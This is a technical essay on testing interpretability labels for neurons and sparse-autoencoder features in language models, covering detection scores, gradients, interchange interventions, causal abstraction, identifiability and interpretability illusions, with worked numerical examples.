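Huang and colleagues tested labels from OpenAI's 2023 project, which had scored them by simulation. Of roughly 300,000 neurons, about 1,700 had a label that scored at least 0.8. The team drew 300 of these at random, so it tested some of the best labels available.

The team first tested the labels by observation. For each label, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted it, and the team put them into sentences. The neurons were active on 64 percent of these phrases. The team also searched a large collection of text for phrases that *did* activate each neuron, and the label covered only half of them. The neuron for "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and it was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. The neuron for "color-related words" was not active on "magenta" but was active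 in a sentence about a woman opening a bakery. The labels did better than chance, since labels paired with random neurons matched essentially nothing, but anyone who relied on them would have been wrong very often.

It may seem odd that a label can score 0.8 and do this badly. OpenAI's score used ten passages, of which five were the neuron's strongest and five were random. Suppose, to take an example from Huang and colleagues, that a neuron is active only on "2000" and its label is "years 2000 and 2001". The label is wrong about half of what it covers, but the score can reveal this only if "2001" appears in one of the random passages. If one passage in 1,000 contains it, the chance is

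$$1 - 0.999^5 \approx 0.005,$$

or about one in 200.

The team then tested neurons with interchange interventions. GPT-2 XL continues "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. The team recorded a neuron's activation on "The year after 2000 is" and put it into the run on the 2023 prompt. If the neuron carries the year, the model should now answer 2001. Other tasks involved converting miles to kilometres, putting verbs into the past tense and naming capitals. The team found no task in which swapping one neuron changed the answer in the expected way.

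They therefore swapped larger and larger groups of neurons, which they chose at random, by GPT-4's score for a label about the relevant concept, or by how closely the neuron's activation followed the concept in the test sentences. Choosing by activation worked much better than the other two methods. In the first layer, swapping the top fifth of neurons by this measure produced 80 percent of the effect of swapping them all. Choosing by GPT-4's labels worked about as well as choosing at random, except for labels about numbers, which did better than random but still far worse than choosing by activation.

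The failure with single neurons is weak evidence against any one label, because a network may represent a year across hundreds of neurons that each contribute a little. The comparison between groups is stronger evidence against the labels, because some neurons in the layer did carry the concept in a way the model used, and GPT-4's labels were mostly no help in finding them. GPT-2 XL dates from 2019 and the labels from early 2023, so these error rates don't apply to current explainers. But the detection score still has the weakness that allowed these labels to pass, as long as the inactive passages in the test are random text.

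### Why watching doesn't settle the effect

Huang's third method found neurons that mattered through observation alone. But Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that careful observation is not enough in general.

As a toy case, suppose that a layer has two activations, $h_1$ and $h_2$, and that $h_2$ is 0 on every text we have. One network outputs $h_1$ and another outputs $h_1 + 5h_2$. Their activations and outputs are identical on these texts, so no correlation, probe or set of example passages can distinguish them. But adding 1 to $h_2$ leaves the first network's output unchanged and raises the second's by 5.

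Guo and colleagues show that when an edit moves the activations in a direction in which the data don't vary, the data are compatible with an effect of any size, up or down. In their own experiments, they sorted prompts into groups that shared a task, an answer and a length, and no group had more than 11 prompts. Eleven points can vary in at most ten dimensions, so nearly all of a typical steering edit lay in directions in which the data didn't vary. More prompts would reduce that share of the edit, but nobody knows how many it would take to eliminate it.

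Researchers who have the weights can get round this by computing the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as each activation increases. To a first approximation, the effect of an edit is the edit times the gradient, averaged over prompts:

$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(h)^\top \nabla F(h)\right]$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations, $\Delta(h)$ is the edit and $\nabla F(h)$ is the gradient of the output $F$. In the toy case, the edit is (0, 1). The gradient is (1, 0) for the first network and (1, 5) for the second, so the formula correctly gives 0 and 5. Computing the gradient for a prompt takes one backward pass, a calculation also used in training.

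One of their examples uses the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", for which Gemma 2 9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. A statistical method that looks only at how features vary with the output had selected 39 features for questions about national languages. Ablating its top-ranked feature, a large edit, moved the probability only to 0.353. Ablating the 23rd-ranked feature, an edit a quarter of the size, raised it to 0.403, which means that this feature had been suppressing the correct answer. The gradient predicted both results closely. The example is only an illustration, because the team chose it afterwards by a rule that admitted only cases where the gradient did better, and no other case qualified.

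The results over all tasks are better evidence. For each ablation that had any effect, the team checked whether each method had predicted the sign of the effect correctly. The gradient was right in 91 to 97 percent of cases, depending on the model. A linear probe, which fits a straight line from a feature's activation to the output, was right in 17 to 35 percent. This is below chance mainly because the probe used only the last token of the prompt. If a feature was active only on earlier tokens, the probe predicted no change, which the team counted as wrong. Probes that averaged over all the tokens rarely had this problem, but their predictions still disagreed with the gradient's about the direction of the effect in 16 to 54 percent of cases.

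The size of the effect was further off than its direction. When the team steered with the features that the statistical method had selected, the first-order effect was typically 3 to 5 percent of what the straight line implied. Guo and colleagues trace such gaps to three causes, which are easiest to see in small examples:

- The output may not follow a straight line. If it is flat at low activations, flat at high ones and jumps in between, a line through prompts at both ends is steep, but a small push at either end does nothing.
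- Another feature may be doing the work. If two features are always active together and the network uses only the second, the first predicts the output perfectly and has no effect on it. With 101 features labelled "plural nouns" in one collection, this must be a common risk.
- In ablation, the edit may be largest just where the network is most sensitive to it. Suppose that a feature has an activation of 10 on one prompt in ten and 0 on the rest, and that the gradient along it is 1 on that prompt and 0 elsewhere. Ablation changes the output by −1 on average. Multiplying the average edit (−1) by the average gradient (0.1) gives −0.1, which is ten times too small.

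The gradient describes only the effect of small changes. It still had the right sign nearly every time for a push as large as the feature's highest activation, but at five times that strength it was off by more than half for most features. On new prompts, sets of features chosen by gradient had larger ablation effects than sets chosen by correlation in all 28 combinations of model and task. They also had larger effects than sets chosen by the method from the Turkish example in 23 of the 28, but with so few tasks that advantage could be due to chance.

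None of these experiments involved labels in words. But an explainer that reads the passages where a feature is active also has only correlational evidence, so its labels are no better a guide than a correlation to what an edit would do. These findings are compatible with Huang's result because the edits were different. Huang and colleagues swapped in activations that the model had produced on another prompt, which keeps the edit closer to the range of the data, and they changed hundreds of neurons at once, whereas Guo and colleagues zeroed at most ten features.

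### A different effect in every context

An effect on one prompt may not carry over to another. Ablating the 23rd-ranked feature raised the probability of "Turkish" by about 5 percentage points on one prompt. It raised the probability of "Arabic" by only 1.4 points after a prompt about Lebanon, and the probability of "Italian" by less than 1 point after a prompt about Italy.

Hoang and colleagues measured this kind of variation for thousands of features. They ablated each feature in up to 64 contexts and recorded the change in every token's logit, which is the score that the network gives a token before it turns the scores into probabilities. Each context gives one arrow, $\Delta_i$, with a coordinate for every token in the vocabulary. The consistency of the feature is the average cosine between pairs of arrows:

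$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq k} \cos(\Delta_i, \Delta_k)$$

If ablation always lowers "France" and changes little else, the arrows coincide and $C$ is 1. If it lowers "apple" in one context, "car" in another and "king" in a third, the arrows are at right angles and $C$ is 0.

The team expected two kinds of feature to behave differently and named them after programming terms. A *value-like* feature is tied to a piece of information, such as the country a city is in. A *pointer-like* feature is tied to an operation, such as copying the word that came next last time. The team took the pointer-like features from the four tasks above. To find value-like features, they searched for those needed to make the model place Paris in Japan without changing the city's other attributes, such as its language.

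Only 3 of the 239 pointer-like features had one consistent direction of effect. The value-like features were hardly better:

| SAE design | Value-like features with enough data | One consistent direction | Some pattern in a few dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original sparsity penalty | 7,715 | 5 | 1,078 |
| *k* largest amounts | 1,167 | 14 | 424 |
| *k* largest, with nested dictionaries | 1,750 | 6 | 530 |

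A single arrow could describe the effects of 25 of 10,632 value-like features, although between 14 and 36 percent had some simpler pattern. The effects of most of the others, and of 159 of the pointer-like features, fitted none of the patterns the team had defined. These results come from one layer of one fairly small model.

This is a problem for people who want to control a model by changing a feature, but it is less clearly a problem for labels. If a feature's label is "copy the word that followed this phrase before", its effect *ought* to differ between contexts, because the word to copy differs. The right test of that label is whether ablation lowers the probability of the word due to be copied on each prompt, and a feature could pass that test every time with $C$ close to 0. The measure is also strict for a feature labelled "France", since it counts every token in the vocabulary. Ablation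 might reliably make "France" less likely and the feature could still score low, because the probability goes to "Japan" in one sentence and "Spanish" in another. To judge the label, we would need to measure the change in "France" alone.

Ablating an SAE feature always changes the layer's activations along the same direction, and only the size of the change depends on the context. The effect on the output varies because later layers process that change differently depending on what else is in the prompt.

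### Labels for what a feature does

If the passages that activate a feature are a poor guide to its effects, an analyst can label the effects directly. She amplifies the feature on a range of prompts, lists the words that become more likely, and describes what they have in common. Gur-Arieh and colleagues' feature was active on business competition and promoted the concept of war. It needs such a label because no set of passages that activate it would have suggested "war".

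*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes an automated version for groups of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. The labelling model receives up to 100 examples, each containing the text so far, the actual next token, and the model's top predictions with and without the group of neurons. It is told to compare the two sets of predictions and ignore the topic of the text. Some of the categories it can choose from have obvious input-side counterparts, such as groups that promote the vocabulary of football leagues or abstract algebra. Another category is for groups that promote a single token in contexts with nothing in common, where an explainer looking for a shared theme would either find none or invent one.

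The choice of label matters most for steering. Arad and colleagues distinguish "input features", which mainly capture patterns in the text, from "output features", which have a recognisable effect on the output. The same feature rarely does both. Someone who wants a model to write about war should therefore search for features by their effect, since a search through passages about war could miss the feature for business competition. In a preliminary note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner report that a feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether it will steer the model.

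For neurons, part of the output-side label is already in the weights. Each neuron has a fixed list of numbers, $w$, and adds $a \times w$ to the activations passed to later layers, where $a$ is the neuron's activation and depends on the context. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap therefore call a neuron a "context-gated steering vector". On this view, a full label has the form "when the text is like this, add that", and the usual procedure gives only the "when" part.

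In their companion study, one neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct helps the model write "John" both when a prompt calls for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when a prompt asks who wrote the fourth Gospel. "John" is a short and accurate label for what the neuron adds in both cases. But an analyst who saw these two prompts would probably call the neuron polysemantic, since password cracking and the New Testament are unrelated. The automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention "John".

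The sign of the activation can also mislead. This neuron raises the logit of "John" when its activation is negative. If $w$ lowers that logit by 2 per unit of activation and the activation is −3 (invented numbers), the contribution is −3 × −2 = +6. An analyst who read only the passages with the highest positive activations would miss the ones where the neuron promotes "John".

The "John" neuron fits Shone and Dunlap's finding that neurons add two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of cases. When they moved a neuron's output to other layers, it kept roughly the same meaning in most of them. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. This helps explain why Huang and colleagues could never change an answer with a single neuron.

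Despite the 1 percent figure, a neuron may need more than one output-side label. It could add one concept now and another later, for instance by changing sign, and Tigges and colleagues found some neurons with more than one mode of use. Also, $w$ gives only what the neuron adds at its own layer. Later layers can turn the same addition into different outputs, as they can with SAE features. Labels that cover both what activates a neuron and what it adds still seem useful. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by both criteria and steered models about as well as trained methods do. The neurons also detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

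### Does a mismatch refute the label?

Suppose a feature labeled "plural nouns" passes its detection test, but ablating it doesn't change the model's choice of verb, even though we expected it to. Whether the label is wrong depends on what the analyst meant by it. The result can't falsify a claim about which texts activate the feature, but it is evidence against a claim that the model *uses* the feature to choose the verb.

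A missing effect is strong evidence against a label only if the experiment could have found an effect. An edit may change nothing because the network has a backup route, because the concept is spread over hundreds of neurons, or because the SAE entry is one of the idle ones that Bal describes. A missing effect is stronger evidence when another edit on the same prompts does change the verb, since this shows that an effect was possible. The labels from 2023 failed by this standard, because editing other neurons in the same layers did change the answers. Many had already failed as input-side labels before anyone intervened, so limiting the claim to inputs doesn't rescue them.

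When changing a feature has an unexpected effect, the feature's original label can still be correct. "War" does not replace "business competition", because one label describes the inputs that activate the feature and the other describes its effect on the output. An experiment could have shown either label to be wrong, so disagreement between input-side and output-side labels is only the weak kind of observer dependence.

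This defence is risky because if an analyst can call any label "input-side only" after it fails, no intervention will ever count against a label. She has to state before the test whether the label describes only what activates the feature or also what the feature does, and that claim should match how people will use the label. A "deception" feature that is reliably active on deceptive text may be useful for detecting deception. But someone who plans to make a model honest by ablating the feature needs evidence that the ablation changes the model's behaviour, and a detection score of 0.95 isn't evidence of that.

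## If a label passes a causal test, is it the only one that fits?

Suppose an analyst changes the "plural nouns" feature and the verb changes as she predicted. If a different label would have led her to the same prediction, the result supports both labels equally. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, borrow the term "identifiable" from statistics to describe this problem. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that fits the evidence a method admits. They studied networks small enough to try nearly every explanation, and the usual tests almost never narrowed these to one.

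### Swapping values between two runs

These tests rely on causal abstraction. The analyst writes a simple algorithm whose variables have known meanings, then proposes a mapping from some of the network's activations to values of those variables. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if changing a variable always has the same effect on the output as changing the matching activations.

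For verb agreement, the algorithm could have a single variable, V, for whether the subject is singular or plural. It outputs "are" if V is plural and "is" if V is singular. Suppose the analyst thinks that one direction in one layer carries V. She can test this with interchange interventions, like the ones Huang and colleagues used to swap years. She takes the activation along that direction from a source prompt, "The key to the cabinet", and puts it into a run on a base prompt, "The keys to the cabinet". The same swap in the algorithm makes V singular, so the algorithm outputs "is". If she is right, the network should also give "is" a higher probability than "are".

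Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps in which the two outputs match:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|X|^2} \sum_{b \in X} \sum_{s \in X} \mathbf{1}\left[A(b, s) = N(b, s)\right]$$

Here $X$ is the set of inputs, $A(b, s)$ is the algorithm's output on base $b$ when the variable takes its value from source $s$, and $N(b, s)$ is the network's output after the matching swap. The bracket equals 1 if the two outputs match and 0 otherwise. Four prompts make 16 pairs, so 14 matches would give an IIA of 0.875. When there are many prompts, researchers test a random sample of pairs.

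If the inputs are badly chosen, more than one label can get a perfect score. Suppose the two nouns in every prompt are both singular or both plural, as in "The keys to the cabinets". V could then be the number of the subject or the number of the noun nearest the verb. The two algorithms make the same prediction for every swap, so they get the same IIA. Adding "The key to the cabinets" would distinguish them. Méloux and colleagues wanted to know whether more than one label can still fit when the test covers every possible input.

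### Two ways to compute XOR

They mostly used XOR ("exclusive or"), which takes two inputs and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. There are several ways to compute it, including these two:

- (a or b) and not (a and b)
- (a and not b) or (b and not a)

| a | b | a or b | a and b | a and not b | b and not a | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
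| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two formulas always give the same output, but their intermediate variables differ. The variable "a or b" is 1 on three of the four inputs, while "a and not b" is 1 on only one.

An intervention can distinguish these variables. With (1, 1) as the base input and (1, 0) as the source, "a or b" is 1 on both, so replacing its base value with its source value leaves the first algorithm's output at 0. "A and not b" is 0 on the base and 1 on the source, so the same replacement changes the second algorithm's output to 1. If an analyst replaces a neuron's activation on the base with its activation on the source and the network's output stays at 0, that neuron doesn't carry "a and not b" by itself.

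One network can still fit several algorithms. Different neurons may carry different variables, and the analyst also has to choose a cut-off above which a neuron's activation counts as 1. Suppose a neuron computes a + b, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. It represents "a or b" with a cut-off of 0.5 and "a and b" with a cut-off of 1.5. Méloux and colleagues list a real neuron like this, which fits "not both" with a cut-off of −0.003 and "neither" with a cut-off of 0.321.

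### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Their main example had two inputs, two layers of three neurons, and one output. They searched for explanations in two ways.

In the first, they began with the network. They removed parts of it in every possible combination and found 85 sub-networks, or circuits, that still computed XOR perfectly. They then listed every set of logical labels for each circuit's neurons that was consistent with the neurons' activations. This gave an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

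In the second, they began with an algorithm and looked for groups of neurons that could stand for its variables. They tried only two algorithms on this network and found 159 mappings with an IIA of 1, including at least one for each algorithm.

The explanations differ less than these totals suggest. For another network of the same size, Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit, and many of them differ only in cases that never arise. For instance, one neuron stands for "not both" and another for "neither". A later neuron can be labeled "at least one of those two is 1" or "the first of those is 1". These two labels differ only when "not both" is false and "neither" is true, which no input can produce. If we count interpretations as the same when they give every neuron the same value on all four inputs, only six of the 24 are distinct.

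The causal test was also stricter than the totals suggest. Méloux and colleagues tried 56 formulas for XOR on this second network, and only four had a mapping with an IIA of 1. None of the four contains "a and not b", so the test seems to have ruled out the second formula above. Two of the four are the other two with some 0s and 1s exchanged, which leaves the first formula and a longer version of it with a redundant step. Each formula still had more than one mapping, because either of two neurons could carry "a or b", but these mappings differ only in where the network computes that value.

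Requiring a perfect IIA greatly reduced the number of possible explanations here, but left more than one. Across many networks, Méloux and colleagues found that widening the layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

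Méloux and colleagues trained networks with three neurons per layer to compute between one and six logic gates at once. They expected a network computing more gates to have less spare capacity. The number of explanations of both kinds fell as the gates increased from one to four, then showed no clear change.

### When any algorithm fits any network

These experiments used simple mappings that only sorted the activations of neurons into 0s and 1s. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if there are no limits on the mapping, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that performs the task. Putnam's argument about the rock therefore has a counterpart that holds even under interventions.

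Their mappings turn a layer's activations into a new list of the same length, in a way that can be reversed. Certain places in the new list stand for the algorithm's variables. To make a swap, the analyst converts the activations, replaces the numbers in those places, converts the list back and lets the network finish. The theorem rests on five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as all finite strings of text are.
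2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
3. At every layer, there are some activations that would lead to each possible output.
4. The network has enough room to hold the algorithm's variables in the order in which the algorithm computes them.
5. The network performs the task correctly.

Sutter and colleagues consider these assumptions reasonable for modern networks. They prove that, if we ignore rounding, the second is almost certain to hold for a language model with random weights.

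The second assumption means that the input can always be identified from a layer's activations. A mapping can therefore work as a lookup table from those activations to the values the algorithm's variables should have for that input. Suppose the analyst takes the value of "a or b" from a run on (1, 1) and puts it into a run on (0, 0). In the first XOR algorithm, "a or b" is now 1 and "a and b" is still 0, so the output should be 1. The third assumption means that some activations make the network output 1, and the mapping can convert the edited values into those activations. The swap has the predicted effect, but only because the mapping was built to produce it.

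Such mappings can also be learned in practice. Sutter and colleagues trained a small network on the child's task with the two pairs of pictures, which is to decide whether both pairs match or both don't. They then fitted complex mappings to an untrained version with random weights and reached an IIA of over 80 percent. For language models, they used the task about Mary and John, with an algorithm whose only variable is the order of the names. Complex mappings reached an IIA of 100 percent on randomly initialised Pythia models, which can't do the task and so don't meet the theorem's fifth assumption. The high IIA must therefore have come from the mapping.

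The theorem no longer applies if the analyst can use only linear mappings. In these experiments, a linear mapping could only rotate or reflect the space of activations. The directions the analyst chooses to stand for a variable have to work for every pair of inputs. Those directions determine the activations after each swap, so she can't map an edited list to whichever activations give the right answer. A Pythia model with 410 million weights began to learn the task about 3,000 steps into training. The most complex mapping had a nearly perfect IIA throughout, even before training started, while the linear mapping's IIA rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy.

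The restriction assumes that networks represent variables along directions. If a network instead stored a variable as the distance from some point, whatever the direction, a linear mapping could miss it. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that networks do represent some concepts non-linearly. They argue that a linear mapping may miss part of what the network does, an unrestricted one will find any algorithm, and there is no principled way to choose a level of complexity in between.

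Testing a mapping on new data partly solves this problem. When Sutter and colleagues tested a complex mapping on names that were not in its training data, its IIA was low, as we would expect if the mapping were a lookup table. This test requires no assumption about directions.

### Can a direction work by accident?

Linear mappings can mislead as well, according to Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* They studied swaps along a single direction, which they call subspace patching, and illustrated the problem with a network that copies its input $x$ to its output $y$ through three neurons:

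$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

The third neuron seems to carry the input. The first neuron is disconnected, because changing it never affects the output. The second is dormant, because it is always 0 but would affect the output if it changed.

Let the base input be 1 and the source input 5, so the activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Patching the third neuron gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, the same as for the source input. We can also patch along the direction halfway between the first two neurons, (0.71, 0.71, 0). The source's activation along this direction is 3.54 and the base's is 0.71, so the patch adds 2.83 times the direction. This gives (3, 2, 1) and an output of 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The difference in the first neuron, which is disconnected from the output, has activated the second, which is normally dormant. This patch therefore works just as well as the first, even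 though neither of these neurons normally carries the input to the output.

Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion, and they found an example in GPT-2 using the Mary-and-John task. They used an optimiser to search for a direction that, when patched, makes the model act as if the names had come in the other order. They searched separately in a block of neurons that earlier research had found to contribute little to the task and in the residual stream, the running total to which every part of the model adds its output. This table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. At 100 percent the preference disappears, and above that it reverses.

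| What they patched | Block of neurons | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction they found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All the activations at that place | −8% | 123.6% |

The direction in the residual stream works for the right reason, but in the block of neurons, most of the effect depends on a part of the direction that can't influence the output by itself. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random numbers, so a successful patch there is poor evidence that the block learned anything about the order of names.

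Some of the researchers who had developed the search method objected to the word "illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, applied the test in the table's second row to the three-neuron network. The direction of the third neuron, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect on the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with only the second part raises the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so 80 percent of the effect is gone. The third neuron's direction therefore fails the test, although Makelov and colleagues considered it genuine.

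This calculation keeps the remaining part at its reduced length. By the same method, the supposedly illusory direction keeps 40 percent of its effect, more than the genuine one does. If we instead stretch each remaining part to length one, as patching along a direction normally requires, both directions keep their whole effect. Wu and colleagues are right that the test can't identify the illusion in this network, but the reason is that the network has only one output number, so the effective parts of all directions lie along the same line. GPT-2's block of neurons has 768 outputs, and the test can distinguish directions there.

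They argue more broadly that activations naturally vary in ways that later layers ignore, so it is normal for a direction in the network to have a disconnected part. The illusory patch and the patch to the third neuron both put the network in a state that no input produces, so this doesn't distinguish them. Every real input gives activations of the form (x, 0, x), whereas patching the third neuron can give (1, 0, 5). Makelov and colleagues concede that a rotation of the three neurons would swap the two directions' roles, so the "genuine" direction in the toy network is genuine only if we treat individual neurons as the natural units.

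Wu and colleagues also doubt that the GPT-2 result would mislead anyone. Patching the direction in the block of neurons changed the model's answer only 4.2 percent of the time, compared with 74.8 percent in the residual stream, and they interpret 4 percent as a failure to find anything. They point out that the measure in the table can reach 50 percent when the probability of the correct name drops only from 0.505 to 0.5025. That is true, but GPT-2's typical odds in favour of the correct name were about 33 to 1, and a reduction of 46.7 percent on that measure brings them down to about 6 to 1. Several parts of a model often contribute to the same behaviour, so a shift of this size from one part could matter. Still, an analyst who relied on IIA would have rejected this direction.

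Makelov and colleagues found a stronger effect with facts, where a patch could change a model's answer about the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome. Wu and colleagues reply that the optimiser found each direction from a single pair of facts and that nobody tested it on others. Such a direction may only mean "give the other prompt's answer".

The two sides also disagree about what it means for a network to use a direction. The block of neurons might play no part in the task, or it might contain two signals about the order of names that normally cancel out. Makelov and colleagues admit that they have no definition of the true explanation to settle this. They prefer the first account because they expect such a direction in every block between two communicating parts of a model, and it would be surprising if all those blocks contained cancelling signals. The result with random weights supports them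 by removing the main reason to believe in cancelling signals, though a particular trained block could still contain them.

### Does it matter if several explanations fit?

One pragmatic response, from Méloux and colleagues, is that people may need an explanation only to predict or control a network, in which case any explanation that lets them do so is good enough. Physics has a similar case: the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics use different basic quantities but make the same predictions.

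The comparison with physics works only for explanations that make the same predictions in *every* case. Two labels for a feature may make the same predictions for every prompt in a test but different predictions for other prompts, so anyone who needs a label to hold in unfamiliar situations still has to know which one is right.

Another response is to set stricter requirements for an explanation. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation should account for all of the network's states, and that an analyst who leaves out a component should show that it makes no difference. Preferring the simplest circuit is not enough, since simplicity didn't single out one explanation in their experiments.

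In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) test whether two models use the same algorithm, without identifying the algorithm. They make variants of each model by altering components that play no part in the task, then check whether a model's activations are consistently more similar to those of its own variants than to those of the other model. If there is no consistent difference, the score is close to 1 and the models probably share an algorithm.

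They first tried this on a task with known answers, deciding whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They built models for six algorithms, four that sort the list and two that count. Pairs of models with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs with different sorting algorithms scored 0.43 on average, and pairs with one sorting and one counting algorithm scored 0.01. On the Mary-and-John task, scores averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier findings that the two families solve the task with different circuits.

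The method can show that two models do *not* share an explanation, which is useful for deciding whether to transfer labels from one to the other. But to make the variants, Sun and Toneva relied on published circuits to identify the components the task depends on. If several circuits fit, the score may depend on which one the researcher uses.

### Different circuits with the same function

The many circuits may not really be rivals. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, June 2026) tested this on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, so that after "A B C D … A B C" the right answer is D. The rule is the same whether the words are rare or common. The researchers sorted words into four groups by how often they occur in the training data, and made a fifth group by mixing all four. They ran a standard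 circuit-finding program three times on each group in each model, which gave 75 circuits.

The circuits looked different. Bayat Makou and colleagues measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of connections they share by the number that appear in either. In the largest model, circuits from different groups of words had an average overlap of 0.37, but circuits from the same group averaged only 0.39, so most of the variation came from repeating the analysis and not from the words.

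The differences between the circuits also reflected little difference in function. Some connections appeared only in the circuits for one group of words, but adding them to the connections shared by all the circuits improved accuracy on other groups 81 to 97 percent as much as on that group. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most groups recovered at least 99 percent of a circuit's performance. Interchange interventions indicated that the model's activations on rare and common words were interchangeable.

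A method that never finds differences would give the same results, so the team also trained small models on a task with two rules. The model had to copy an answer from the prompt after one cue and recall an answer from memory after another. In six models where direct ablation had confirmed that different components handled the two rules, the method correctly found that these circuits differed in function.

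This is good evidence that two different circuits can be partial descriptions of one mechanism. If a model has several routes for the same information, a program that deletes connections one at a time may keep only some of them, and small differences in the data can determine which. An analyst should therefore check whether each circuit works on the other's inputs before concluding that they compute different things.

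The mechanism may still have more than one correct description. Méloux and colleagues found both that circuits were not unique and that each circuit had many interpretations. The Pythia experiments address only the first problem. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared connections between whole components and did not examine the features inside them. Two analysts could agree that all 75 circuits do the same job and still label the features involved differently.

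### How much carries over to large models?

We can't infer from the counts for the XOR networks how many explanations a language model has. XOR has four inputs and therefore 16 swaps for each variable. In four of these, the base and the source are the same input, so nothing changes. That leaves 12 yes-or-no results to test many candidate explanations. For a language model, an analyst can write as many new prompts as she likes and can use each one to rule out candidates.

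Large models are also far wider than the XOR networks and perform far more tasks. In the small networks, extra width increased the number of explanations, while extra tasks reduced it. Méloux and colleagues varied the two separately, so their results don't show which effect would be larger in a language model. They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 valid circuits in its final layers. But they had built those layers with only three neurons each to make them searchable, so this is still a result about a very small network.

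The finding that more than one circuit can be valid carries over at least to the Pythia models. So does the problem with unrestricted mappings, because the theorem applies to networks of any size that meet its assumptions, and the experiments with random Pythia models support it. A high IIA is therefore weak evidence for a label in a large model when it comes from a complex mapping, especially one tested on names or facts from its training. It is much better evidence when it comes from a linear mapping tested on new prompts.

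It is less clear whether large models have rival *labels* that pass such a test. Méloux and colleagues tried all 56 formulas on the XOR network, and the ones that passed were closely related. If language models are similar, the remaining labels for a feature might differ only in detail. To find out, researchers would have to test two algorithms with different variables, using the same linear mappings and the same new prompts. Sutter and colleagues compared several algorithms this way on a small network, but they tested only one on language models.

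## How can a label be tested against its rivals?

Two labels for a feature can both look right for a long time if nobody writes them down side by side and looks for a case where they lead to different predictions. Researchers usually carry out only part of such a comparison. For the label "plural nouns", a full test would go as follows:

1. State the claim and its scope before seeing any results. The analyst might write that, in English web text, the feature is active on plural nouns and makes plural verbs more likely. She then can't decide after a failure that she only meant recipes, or only the input side.
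2. Write down rival labels, including dull ones such as "words ending in s". Otherwise a label can win because it had no competition.
3. Test the labels on texts where they disagree. This prevents her from counting evidence that fits every label as support for her own.
4. Include near misses. "Lens" and "bus" can expose a label that is too broad, while random passages rarely will. McCann's discrimination scoring does the same job for features with similar labels.
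5. Run the same test on a random control. As Korznikov and colleagues found with partly random SAEs, a high score may reveal little about what training did.
6. Repeat the test on text from another source, and retrain the SAE from a new seed. This catches labels that fit one collection of text and features that belong to one training run.
7. Intervene, and measure both the predicted effect and effects that the label gives no reason to expect. Ablation should move probability from "are" to "is" without changing the verb's tense or the topic. Lamsiyah and colleagues also recommend a null edit, which goes through the whole procedure without changing the feature, and comparison edits of the same size. These help to rule out general damage to the network.
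8. Report every test, including failures and experiments that did not run. One success in one attempt means much more than one success in twenty.

A label can also fail because the feature itself is erratic. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) tests for this without a written label, by checking whether a feature activates on new texts similar to those known to activate it. If it often doesn't activate, no short label is likely to predict its activations well.

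### Twenty sentences and two labels

The third step matters most for choosing between labels, and a small calculation shows why. All the numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose a feature is active on "keys" in "The keys are on the table". An analyst labels it "plural nouns", and the rival label is "subjects of plural verbs". She writes 20 sentences in which a plural noun is not the subject of a plural verb, such as "She dropped the keys". The feature should be active on the plural noun in each sentence with probability 0.9 if her label is right, and 0.1 if the rival is right. It is active in 6 of the 20 sentences.

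To get the probability of this result under each label, we multiply the probabilities for the 20 sentences. The ratio of the two products, called the likelihood ratio, is

$$\frac{P(\text{result} \mid \text{subjects of plural verbs})}{P(\text{result} \mid \text{plural nouns})} = \frac{0.1^6 \times 0.9^{14}}{0.9^6 \times 0.1^{14}} = 9^8 \approx 43 \text{ million.}$$

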